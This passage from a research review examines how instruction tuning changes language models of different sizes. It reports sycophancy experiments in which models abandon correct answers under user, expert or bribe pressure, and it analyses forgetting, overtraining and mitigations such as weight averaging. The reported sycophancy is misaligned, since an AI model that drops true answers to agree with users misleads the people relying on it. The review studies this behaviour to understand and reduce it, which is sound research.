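| Pressure towards the false answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses it | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user is fairly confident of it | 34% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
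| The user believes it with some doubt | 24% |
| Most people endorse it | 21% |
| The user is very unsure of it | 17% |

The other five kinds were controls that named no answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor or an unconditional reward. These controls flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so the models were reacting to the endorsement of a false answer, not just to the mention of status or money.

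The researchers compared models by their flip rates under the kind of pressure that affected each one most. By this measure, tuning made the model more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

Tuning could severely harm small models. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the worst-case flip rate rose by a median of 42 percentage points where tuning hurt and fell by a median of 9 where it helped. But Pandere and colleagues found that tuning made three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters more resistant to terse false statements.

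The effect of tuning differed significantly between the smaller and larger halves of the pairs (p = 0.0008), although the test treats the 23 pairs as independent when they come from only six families. As model size increased within a family, the effect changed from harm to benefit only once in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but went back and forth in the other four families.

### What tuning changes at each size

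For a closer comparison, De Marez and colleagues used only facts that both models in a pair preferred under the neutral prompt. Tuning cut the overall flip rate on these from 23.3% to 16.3%. The reduction was largest when users stated their own belief (9.1 percentage points), smaller for endorsements by other people (6.3) and close to zero for bribes (0.7). With bribes, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had abandoned, but abandoned 301 that the base models had kept.

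Tuning raised the truth margin by a median of 10.75 logits (differences in log-probability), which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 47,000. The sensitivity part was −2.67, so pressure also moved the tuned models further than the untuned ones.

These figures need careful interpretation because the tuned models' margins were spread 3.9 times as widely as the base models'. If tuning only multiplied every log-probability difference by four, margins would be much larger but the same answers would flip, because the push would grow by the same factor. De Marez and colleagues nevertheless treat the raw 10.75 as the relevant measure of protection because flips happen on the raw scale, but this seems to overstate the protection.

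Other reported figures account for the stretching by dividing each model's margins and shifts by the standard deviation of its own margins. On this scale, tuning still increases the margin by 1.10 standard deviations, but the difference in sensitivity shrinks to 0.15 in the tuned models' favour, too little to distinguish from zero. On average, then, tuning protects a model by making it more confident in the truth, but relative to that confidence, the model is about as easy to sway as before.

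Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer are the exception. Tuning made them more sensitive to pressure per unit of confidence, by a median of 0.91 standard deviations, and increased their margins only modestly. The next table shows, in raw logits, how sensitivity and margin change between the smallest and largest model in a family.

| Versions compared | Margin part | Sensitivity part |
|---|---|---|
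| Base models | +2.88 | −0.85 |
| Tuned models | +7.68 | +1.44 |

Larger base models had wider margins but were slightly more sensitive to false claims, and their flip rates showed no clear trend with size. In tuned models, margins widened much faster with size and sensitivity fell, so flip rates fell steadily. This is why the benefit of tuning grows with size, even though tuning can make small models give in more often.

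To check that these two parts explain the reversal, the researchers simulated base and tuned models with the same average margin and average sensitivity at each size. The share of their regression's explained variation that comes from the interaction between size and tuning fell by about 80% (95% interval 55 to 92%). Part of this drop is arithmetic, because margin and shift together determine every flip, so making their whole distributions equal would have removed the interaction completely. The simulation shows that the averages matter more than the rest of the distributions, but not why small and large models differ.

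A wide margin is also a drawback when the model is wrong, because tuned models tend to be overconfident and a model that is very sure of a wrong answer is hard to correct. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could also weaken its resistance to false claims, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

### Limits of the evidence

The paired comparison contains 28,704 results, but they come from only 87 questions, each with up to five false answers and eight kinds of pressure. Resampling the questions puts the overall fall in flips between 5.2 and 8.9 points. The overall benefit is no longer reliable when the 23 model pairs are the unit of analysis, because its direction depends on model size. The comparison also leaves out any fact that only one version of a model preferred under the neutral prompt, so it can't measure knowledge that tuning added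 or removed.

The test measures a model's preference between two letters and gives it no chance to reason or explain. There is some evidence that the result for tuned models extends beyond this format. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 tuned models on roughly 42,000 questions with short written answers, and larger models again gave in to wrong suggestions less often. But when a model's own answer was wrong and the user suggested another wrong one, larger models were no better at finding the right answer. The study included no base models, so it can't show what tuning contributed.

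The tuned models are also their vendors' finished products, so the results can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of later training stages, or show whether a vendor trained its small models differently. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) gives an idea of how much the training recipe can matter by comparing two assistants that different developers made from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base. In one item, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion from the user raised the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse an earlier moral verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised it only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own version. Across 29 model lines, post-training increased yielding in some and reduced it in others.

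The most important limitation of these tests for everyday use is that the false claim always came before the model had answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also tested the claim in a second message, after the model had chosen an answer. When that message was "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong option, post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters switched to X on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several models switched from the answers they had favoured by the widest margins almost as often as from those with the narrowest.

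A vaguer objection had a similar effect. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even at equal margins. This appears to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that base models dropped more answers than tuned ones. But their simulated users went on to give reasons and cite sources, and base models may drop answers more readily when given an argument than when the user only expresses doubt. Neither study tested this explanation.

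### Why other studies seem to disagree

Some of the best-known earlier studies found that larger models are more sycophantic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023; a different Wei from the FLAN study) tested Google's PaLM models on politics, philosophy and research opinions. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user's view by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning increased agreement at every size, by 26.0% for the smallest model.

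These results are compatible with the 56-model study because an opinion question has no true answer, and so no truth margin to counter the user's influence. When the researchers removed the user's views, the PaLM models had no preference for the answers that would have matched them, so even a slight influence could change their answers. The prompts also described the user in some detail, and the researchers suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits that person's view. On factual questions, a larger model may infer the user's view just as well, but it also has a stronger preference for the true answer, which makes it less likely to agree with a false claim.

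One of their results is harder to reconcile. All but the smallest of the instruction-tuned PaLM models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, but models of every size tended to agree with the sum when a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor did. The models may have only slightly preferred the correct answers, since a model that gives every correct answer a probability of 51% still scores 100%. The prompt also combined claimed expertise with the user's own belief, which may sway a model more than either alone. Still, the result shows that larger models don't necessarily resist a user's false claims.

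Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about tuning in a study of models' internal states, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). They tested five matched pairs on misleading cues such as a suggested answer, wrong worked examples or a fabricated earlier reply. The table gives the number of usable cases and the share of them that flipped. A case is usable if the model was right without the cue and, with it, either kept its answer or switched to the one the cue suggested.

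| Pair | Base, usable cases | Base, flipped | Tuned, usable cases | Tuned, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,173 | 0.3% | 12,686 | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,987 | 1.6% | 16,458 | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,437 | 6.6% | 11,290 | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3,707 | 7.6% | 11,046 | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,248 | 54.4% | 15,583 | 23.6% |

The researchers then looked for a direction in each network's internal states that separates flipped cases from resisted ones. In the tuned models, these directions predicted flips on new datasets with average scores of 0.69 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtracting the direction during answering corrected 7 to 20% of the flipped answers. The base models showed this distinction only weakly. In OLMo 2, the one family tested stage by stage, most of the change came with instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning largely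 shapes susceptibility to false claims.

The directions are good evidence that tuning reorganises how a model responds to cues. But flipped cases are also more likely to have had small margins, so a direction that predicts flips may partly track low confidence as well as sensitivity to cues.

The very low flip rates of four base models are less convincing. A base model that chose the same letter whatever the question would be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions and would never flip. The base models had far fewer usable cases than the tuned ones, as we would expect if they were answering this way. Yao and colleagues tested base models from four of these families, all but Gemma, and found that the tuned versions generally flipped less when a plain suggestion came before the question, mainly because their margins were larger. This agrees with what De Marez and colleagues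 found for models of this size.

Yao and colleagues also tested larger models, and their results cast doubt on how far the 56-model trend continues. In Llama 3.1 up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 up to 72 billion, the effect of a user's suggestion did not shrink with size, and among the tuned Qwen models it was largest at 32 and 72 billion. Tuning still widened the margin at every size. Large tuned models may therefore resist false claims because they are more confident in their answers, and could be as easy to sway as smaller ones on facts they know less well.

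## Why smaller models may change more

In the comparison of 56 models, tuning widened the truth margin much more in large models than in small ones. This helps explain why some small models gave in more often after tuning, but not why size would matter. Small models may have less capacity for new information, have had more pre-training per parameter, need to change more to behave like assistants, or tend less to revert to what they learned in pre-training. The cause may instead be that developers train small and large models differently. None of these explanations can hold in general, since the larger models changed more on some measures.

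### Limited capacity

A network can store a limited amount of information, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model close to that limit can learn something new only by overwriting something old, and a small model reaches the limit sooner. On this account, small models should lose more of what they learned in pre-training than large models tuned on the same data.

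Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured this loss in 1,500 tuning runs. They pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then tuned each on text from one of 12 domains, such as emails, computer code or scientific papers from arXiv. From each run they took the checkpoint that best predicted unseen text from the domain, and measured how far its loss on web text had risen. This formula fits the results:

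rise in pre-training loss = A · D^b / ((1 + B · p) · N)^a + E

D is the number of distinct tokens in the tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pre-training text mixed into the tuning data. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each domain. A sets the scale of forgetting, and B sets how well the mixed-in text protects the model. Forgetting grows with more data at a rate set by b and shrinks with model size at a rate set by a. E is the rise that remains at any model size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher during tuning than at the end of pre-training and so undid some of the final refinement.

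For the arXiv papers, A is 1523, a is 0.74, b is 0.30, B is 544 and E is 0.06. With 3 million tuning tokens, the top of the fraction is 1523 · 3,000,000^0.30, or about 133,600. Without pre-training text, the bottom is about 430,000 for the smallest model and 5.46 million for the largest.

| Parameters | Rise with no pre-training text | Rise with 1% pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.311 + 0.06 = 0.371 | 0.078 + 0.06 = 0.138 |
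| 1.27 billion | 0.024 + 0.06 = 0.084 | 0.006 + 0.06 = 0.066 |

The formula takes raw counts of tokens and parameters. If D and N were in millions, the same constants would give the small model a rise of about 136, which makes no sense because random guessing among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.4. The small model's rise of 0.371 is equivalent to having about 45% more equally likely tokens to choose from at each step, compared with 9% more for the large model.

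The part of the rise that depends on model size is nearly 13 times as large in the small model as in the large one. Each doubling of model size cuts this part by 40% for arXiv papers, and by 20 to 43% depending on the domain.

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between the old text and the new. One of their own results counts against this as the main cause. Adding 1% pre-training text to the tuning data removes three quarters of the size-dependent rise and hardly affects how well the model learns the new domain. A model with no capacity left could not have kept both. The small model seems to have forgotten mostly because the tuning loss did not penalise forgetting.

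Capacity does become a limit after extremely long pre-training. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then tuned both on Spanish. During tuning, they penalised any change in a model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

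Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. But a small model needs far more text to reach that loss, so it has also had more training per parameter. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of limited capacity from that of longer training. Nearly all of these models had 46 million parameters or fewer, and the penalty on old text affected forgetting more than size did.

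It is unclear how much of this carries over to the models people use. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, so it may well be close to capacity. For most larger models, the formula predicts very little forgetting. If it held at 7 billion parameters, which nobody has checked, the size-dependent rise in the arXiv example would be 0.007. A rise that small is unlikely to explain why tuning made OLMo-2-7B's stories so much more predictable than those of the 32-billion-parameter version. The formula also describes training on plain text from a domain, and training on instructions may have different effects.

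The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Bethune and colleagues tuned each model at one thirtieth of its highest pre-training rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The smaller models therefore had more than three times the learning rate of the larger ones, and higher rates tend to cause more forgetting. A formula fitted only to the three smaller models did predict the loss of the two larger ones to within 0.83%. But if that loss is around 2.5, an error of 0.83% is about 0.02, almost as large as the effect of interest in the 1.27-billion-parameter model.

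Evidence from instruction tuning at realistic sizes is mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found low to moderate forgetting in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with less in larger models. The worst losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, where a shortage of storage should appear first. Thede and colleagues found no overall trend with size and concluded that forgetting depends mainly on how the training method, the data and the skill being tested interact.

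Kalajdzievski (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that forgetting grows with the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. These parameters were weights added to a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the result is not evidence that larger models forget more.

Models can also forget without anything being overwritten. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar, then tuned them on sentences that never used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer tuning. A fall in a test score soon after tuning may therefore reflect a suppressed behaviour, which takes up as much of the model's capacity as an active one.

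### More pre-training per parameter

Long pre-training could also make a model more easily damaged by a given change to its weights. This would affect small models most, because developers often train every size on the same text, which gives small models more tokens per parameter. Askell and colleagues trained all their models on 400 billion tokens, or about 8 tokens per parameter for the 52-billion-parameter model and 31,000 for the 13-million-parameter model.

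The main evidence comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B and tuned each on the same instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each one. The base model kept improving as pre-training went on, but the tuned model improved only up to about 2.5 trillion tokens. After 3 trillion, the tuned model scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than after 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on school science questions. Its overall performance was back at the level it had reached with 1.5 trillion.

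They found no such decline in OLMo-2-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. That looks like a difference between small and large models, but the 7-billion-parameter model had seen far less text for its size:

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter (approximate) | Worse after tuning than an earlier checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2.4 trillion | 2,400 | No |
| OLMo-1B | 3.1 trillion | 3,100 | Yes |
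| OLMo-2-7B | 3.1 trillion | 440 | No |

If the ratio determines when the problem appears, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show it. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. The two models also belong to different generations of OLMo.

To find out why tuning did more damage to models pre-trained on more text, Springer and colleagues replaced tuning with random noise. They pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, added noise of a fixed size to the weights, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The same noise did more harm to models trained on more text. Limited capacity doesn't easily explain this result, because noise contains no information that could take up room needed for old knowledge. Tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

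A simple mathematical model suggests a reason. Suppose a network with two linear layers learns a set of features one at a time, strongest first, and somebody then adds noise with standard deviation γ to all its weights. Learning the nth feature, of strength σₙ, changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

where d is the width of the network. Learning the feature removes an error of σₙ², but it also gives the noise one more thing to disturb, at a cost of 2dγ²σₙ. If d is 10 and γ is 0.1, then 2dγ² is 0.2. A strong feature with σ = 1 changes the loss by −0.8, so it is well worth learning. A weak one with σ = 0.1 changes it by +0.01, and the network would have been better off stopping before it. Long pre-training consists increasingly of learning weak features.

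Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, suggest that the cause may be the learning rate rather than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. In theory, simple gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable where the loss curves more sharply than 2/η. Lowering η lets the model settle in sharper regions, where a small step changes the loss more. In two models whose developers held the rate constant for most of pre-training, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3 3B, forgetting after tuning also rose sharply at that point.

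Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to an experiment by comparing learning-rate schedules directly, and finds that models tune better when the rate never falls. However, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small pre-training runs, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. Those runs also spent more steps at low rates, so both accounts could be partly right.

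A falling learning rate does not by itself predict any difference between sizes, because developers lower it for large models as well. The token count can't explain everything either. Bethune and colleagues gave all five of their models roughly 80 to 125 tokens per parameter, and the small ones still forgot far more.

### Distance from the target

A large base model may already behave more like an assistant than a small one does. If it gives the example responses a high probability before tuning, the loss starts low and training tends to move the weights less. The side effect of a training step on any other text is proportional to the gradient of the tuning loss, so a model with less to learn should also have smaller side effects.

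Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, measured how close base models of different sizes can get to their tuned versions by prompting alone. They used the assistant prompt that Lin and colleagues had tested on larger models. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement. The table shows the average scores for English.

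| Model | Base, plain prompt | Base, assistant prompt | Tuned | Gap between assistant prompt and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 1.50 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 0.02 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 0.32 |

In both families, the small base model starts much further from its tuned version than the large one does, with or without the assistant prompt, as the explanation requires. But the gap is wider for the 8-billion-parameter Llama than for the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, so family matters at least as much as size. Ponce and Etchegoyhen think preference tuning may be the reason, since only the Llama models had it.

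Tuning had the side effect of lowering the safety score at only one model size. On unsafe requests, EuroLLM 1.7B fell from 2.88 to 1.63, while EuroLLM 9B rose from 2.08 to 5.00. The small base model may have scored fairly well only because its answers were too incoherent to be dangerous. Tuning could then have taught it to answer coherently without teaching it to refuse.

On two tests of writing Python functions, Askell and colleagues' assistant prompt made small models noticeably worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. Because the prompt changed no weights, neither a lack of room nor fragile weights can explain this result. The assistant role itself apparently made the small models perform worse, and it may also cause some of what looks like damage from tuning.

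The pattern didn't hold on every test. On Lambada, where models predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes, with no clear trend. The prompt was also very long, and small models may do worse with any prompt of that length. Testing an equally long prompt about something else would have shown whether the assistant role caused the drop.

The explanation still lacks evidence that side effects grow with how much tuning has to change a model. Ponce and Etchegoyhen measured an intended change, not a side effect. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* might have helped because it also counts gains from instruction tuning, which should be smaller in large models if they have less to learn. But the paper is inconsistent, reporting larger gains at larger sizes in its text and smaller ones in a figure caption.

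In some results, larger models changed more. The large early FLAN models gained more from tuning than the small ones, and truth margins also widened more in large models. A large model can evidently change a great deal even if it starts close to the target.

### A stronger pull back to pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a language model to a chain of springs. Each dataset it has learned from is one spring, and the larger the dataset, the stiffer the spring. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

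size of dataset × change in KL divergence from dataset = constant

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 3 trillion tokens and tunes it on 300 million. The pre-training dataset is 10,000 times as large, so a small disturbance should worsen the model's fit to the tuning data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. The model would then move back towards its pre-trained behaviour. If this effect is stronger in larger models, tuning might change them less.

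Ji and colleagues tested two parts of this idea. The first, which they call resistance, is that a model is easier to move towards its pre-trained state than away from it. They saved checkpoints during instruction tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes as small as 0.0002.

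To test the second part, rebound, researchers tuned models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models that had seen the most positive examples turned negative fastest. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the behaviour they had learned first more quickly initially, then levelled off.

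Resistance is the part that matters for explaining why large models might change less, but there is no evidence that it depends on model size. The experiment included Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The advantage of going backwards was greater in the smaller model in five of the nine comparisons and greater in the larger model in four, which is about what chance would give. The formula doesn't include model size, so it doesn't help either. It also describes a model that learns from all its datasets at once, whereas real models learn from them one after another.

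Only rebound grew with size, and this may simply be because large models learn new behaviour, including bad behaviour, from fewer examples. Negative film reviews aren't a sample of pre-training text, so a model that quickly learns to write them isn't necessarily returning to its pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues also found stronger rebound in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, after 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than after 2 trillion. Those totals are about 2,700 and 1,800 tokens per parameter, roughly the range where OLMo-1B became fragile. A fragile model would lose its tuned behaviour faster even if it had no tendency to return to its pre-trained behaviour.

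A pull towards pre-training would act on everything that tuning had changed, including the changes the developer wanted. If it protects a large model from verbal tics, it should also weaken the model's helpfulness and its refusals, and further training on almost any subject should erode both faster in large models. Thede and colleagues gave existing assistants this kind of further training and found no consistent relation between size and the loss of refusals.

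### Different recipes

Most comparisons of size use released models, which seldom differ only in size. They can also differ in the amount of pre-training. Springer and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B was pre-trained on 1.8 trillion tokens (about 260 per parameter) and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion (about 1,900 per parameter), although the two models are almost the same size and come from the same developer. If long pre-training does make models fragile, a comparison that mixes generations could create an apparent size effect or hide a real one.

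The learning rate may also matter. Rofin and colleagues tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at several learning rates, and compared them at points where they fitted the tuning data equally well. The models tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. In the one model they examined step by step, the internal representations shifted in proportion to the step size, but the loss improved by less and less as the steps got larger. Many small steps therefore reach the same fit with less disturbance than a few large ones. The InstructGPT models had separate learning rates, so some of the differences between them may not be due to size.

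A small model may also change more because much larger models wrote its training data. Much of OLMo 3's post-training data, for example, consists of answers by models with 32 billion parameters or more. These answers are probably quite different from what a 7-billion-parameter model would write, and closer to what a 32-billion-parameter model would write, so training on them could change the smaller model more. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

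If recipes explain most of the apparent size effects, those effects should vary between model families, and they do. The Knobe effect grew with size in Gemma but not in Llama, and in the 56-model study the effect of tuning switched direction cleanly with size in only two of six families. Size effects should also disappear when the recipe is the same for every model, but the FLAN models apparently shared a recipe and the effect of tuning still reversed with size.

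### An experiment to separate them

The explanations are hard to tell apart because size, tokens per parameter and starting ability usually change together, so an experiment would have to vary them separately. One affordable version would pre-train models with 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters on the same text, once with 20 tokens per parameter and once with 2,000. The largest run would need 3.2 trillion tokens, about as many as OLMo-1B saw. Saving each model before and after the learning rate falls would also allow a test of the account by Rofin and colleagues at little extra cost.

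All of the models would then be trained on the same instruction data, using several learning rates and at least three random seeds. People would write the data, so that no model acts as teacher. The predictions differ as follows.

| Explanation | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Add 1% pre-training text to the tuning data, and vary how many new facts the data contain | Small models still forget more, and the difference grows with the number of facts |
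| More pre-training per parameter | Compare sizes at equal tokens per parameter, and add random noise to the untuned weights | The size effect disappears at equal ratios, and noise alone reproduces it at unequal ones |
| Distance from the target | Compare models that give the example responses the same loss before tuning | The size effect disappears |
| Pull back to pre-training | Train the tuned models further, some on pre-training text and some on an unrelated artificial task | Large models lose tuned behaviour faster than small ones, but only on pre-training text |
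| Different recipes | Repeat the tuning with a different learning rate for each size, and with responses from a large model | The size effect is small under the common recipe and returns under the varied ones |

The researchers could compare early checkpoints of the large models with finished small models that have the same starting loss. Early checkpoints have also been trained on fewer tokens per parameter, so the experiment needs two training lengths. The researchers could then fit the equation for the interaction between size and tuning to the results, with d as the extra change for each doubling of size. To see whether d shrinks towards zero, they could add a term for starting loss, tokens per parameter or sensitivity to noise, and another for its interaction with tuning. Three sizes are too few to estimate d precisely, but they could be enough to rule out an explanation that predicts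 no size effect where there is a large one.

When tuning stops affects any comparison between model sizes. In Kalajdzievski's runs, forgetting was almost linear in the tuning loss, so a model that has learned the new data more thoroughly will usually have forgotten more. Comparing sizes after the same number of steps would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of how much each model has learned. Comparing them at the same tuning loss is better, but some small models will never reach the loss of a large one. Marek and colleagues had this problem with their heavily trained models under a strong penalty, and had to count those runs as failures. Reporting both comparisons would be sensible.

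Accuracy alone can miss changes in a model's behaviour. When Kalajdzievski tuned a Llama 2 chat model on new instructions, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of them. The experiment should therefore count changed answers and track pre-training loss, the share of shifted tokens, the predictability of stories and the truth margin. Different explanations may be right for different measures. For instance, limited capacity would mostly affect knowledge, while distance from the target seems more likely to affect style.

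In the closest existing study, Marek and colleagues varied model size and the amount of pre-training together, then tuned every model to the same loss. Their models were tiny, and they tuned them on mathematical web pages. Repeating the experiment with instruction data and models of at least a billion parameters would answer much of the question.

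## Reducing unintended changes

A developer can limit side effects without knowing what causes them. Most methods keep the tuned model close to the original, either by averaging the two afterwards or by changing the training process. They differ in the resources they need and in how much of the intended change they lose.

### Averaging the weights

The simplest method needs no further training. It mixes the weights of the base model and the tuned model:

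W(λ) = (1 − λ) · W(base) + λ · W(tuned)

A λ of 0 gives the base model, and a λ of 1 gives the tuned one. If a weight is 0.20 before tuning and 0.28 after it, a λ of 0.5 sets it to 0.24. The model's behaviour won't necessarily be halfway between that of the two models, so each mix needs its own test.

In 2023, averaging looked like the best option for reducing the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues averaged an RLHF model with the instruction-tuned model, not the base model, and compared this with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and several other methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. Every method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. For a given tax, averaging kept more of the reward than nearly all the others. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat mixing pretraining text into RLHF, the method OpenAI had used to undo much of InstructGPT's alignment tax.

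İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, did average the tuned model with the base model, which they call partial adaptation. They tried nine values of λ on 18 open models and tested each mix on 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt. They also ran AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests against GPT-4's answers. The last column below gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from the fully tuned version.

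| Model | Base score | Tuned score | Best mix | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 0.625 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 0.625 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

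Full tuning strength was never the best for learning from examples. Eleven of the 18 models did best at a tuning strength (λ) of 0.5 or 0.625, and for 17 models, some mix of the base and tuned versions beat both. The gains were small, though, and they come from the same tasks used to pick the best λ, so an improvement of half a point may be noise.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, gaining half a point does not justify losing nearly nine points of win rate. Larger models often lost little win rate at strengths just below full. At a λ of 0.625, Llama 2 70B scored 5.9% higher on the language tasks than its fully tuned version, and its win rate fell by at most 1% in relative terms.

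Averaging is less reliable after heavy training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* tested it on three 7-billion-parameter models that developers had trained extensively on code or reasoning. In two of them, mixing in even a small share of the base model's weights worsened performance, severely in one. The researchers suspect that training had moved the weights too far from their starting point for averaging to work.

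### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes fewer tokens than SFT and also seems to cause less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, with many settings for each method. Reinforcement learning left the model's scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the unrelated tests more.

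They found that forgetting follows one quantity, which a developer can measure without any of the old tasks:

average over new-task prompts of KL(starting model ‖ tuned model)

In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58% in the small network.

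A hypothetical example shows why reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to the original than SFT does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three different wordings, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and answers incorrectly the other 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions between the wordings the same, the probabilities become 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, and the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If SFT teaches only the third wording, because the writer of the examples preferred it, the new model also answers correctly every time, but the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6.

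The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges on the always-correct model closest to the starting one. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but two experiments support the explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. In the image network, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were the correct ones closest to what the network already predicted. The choice of training answers therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the choice of algorithm does.

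The trade-off between learning a new task and keeping general abilities didn't improve with model size. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general abilities, but high chemistry scores came with substantial losses in those abilities at every size. They repeated only SFT, and only on this task, so the results don't show whether the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on size.

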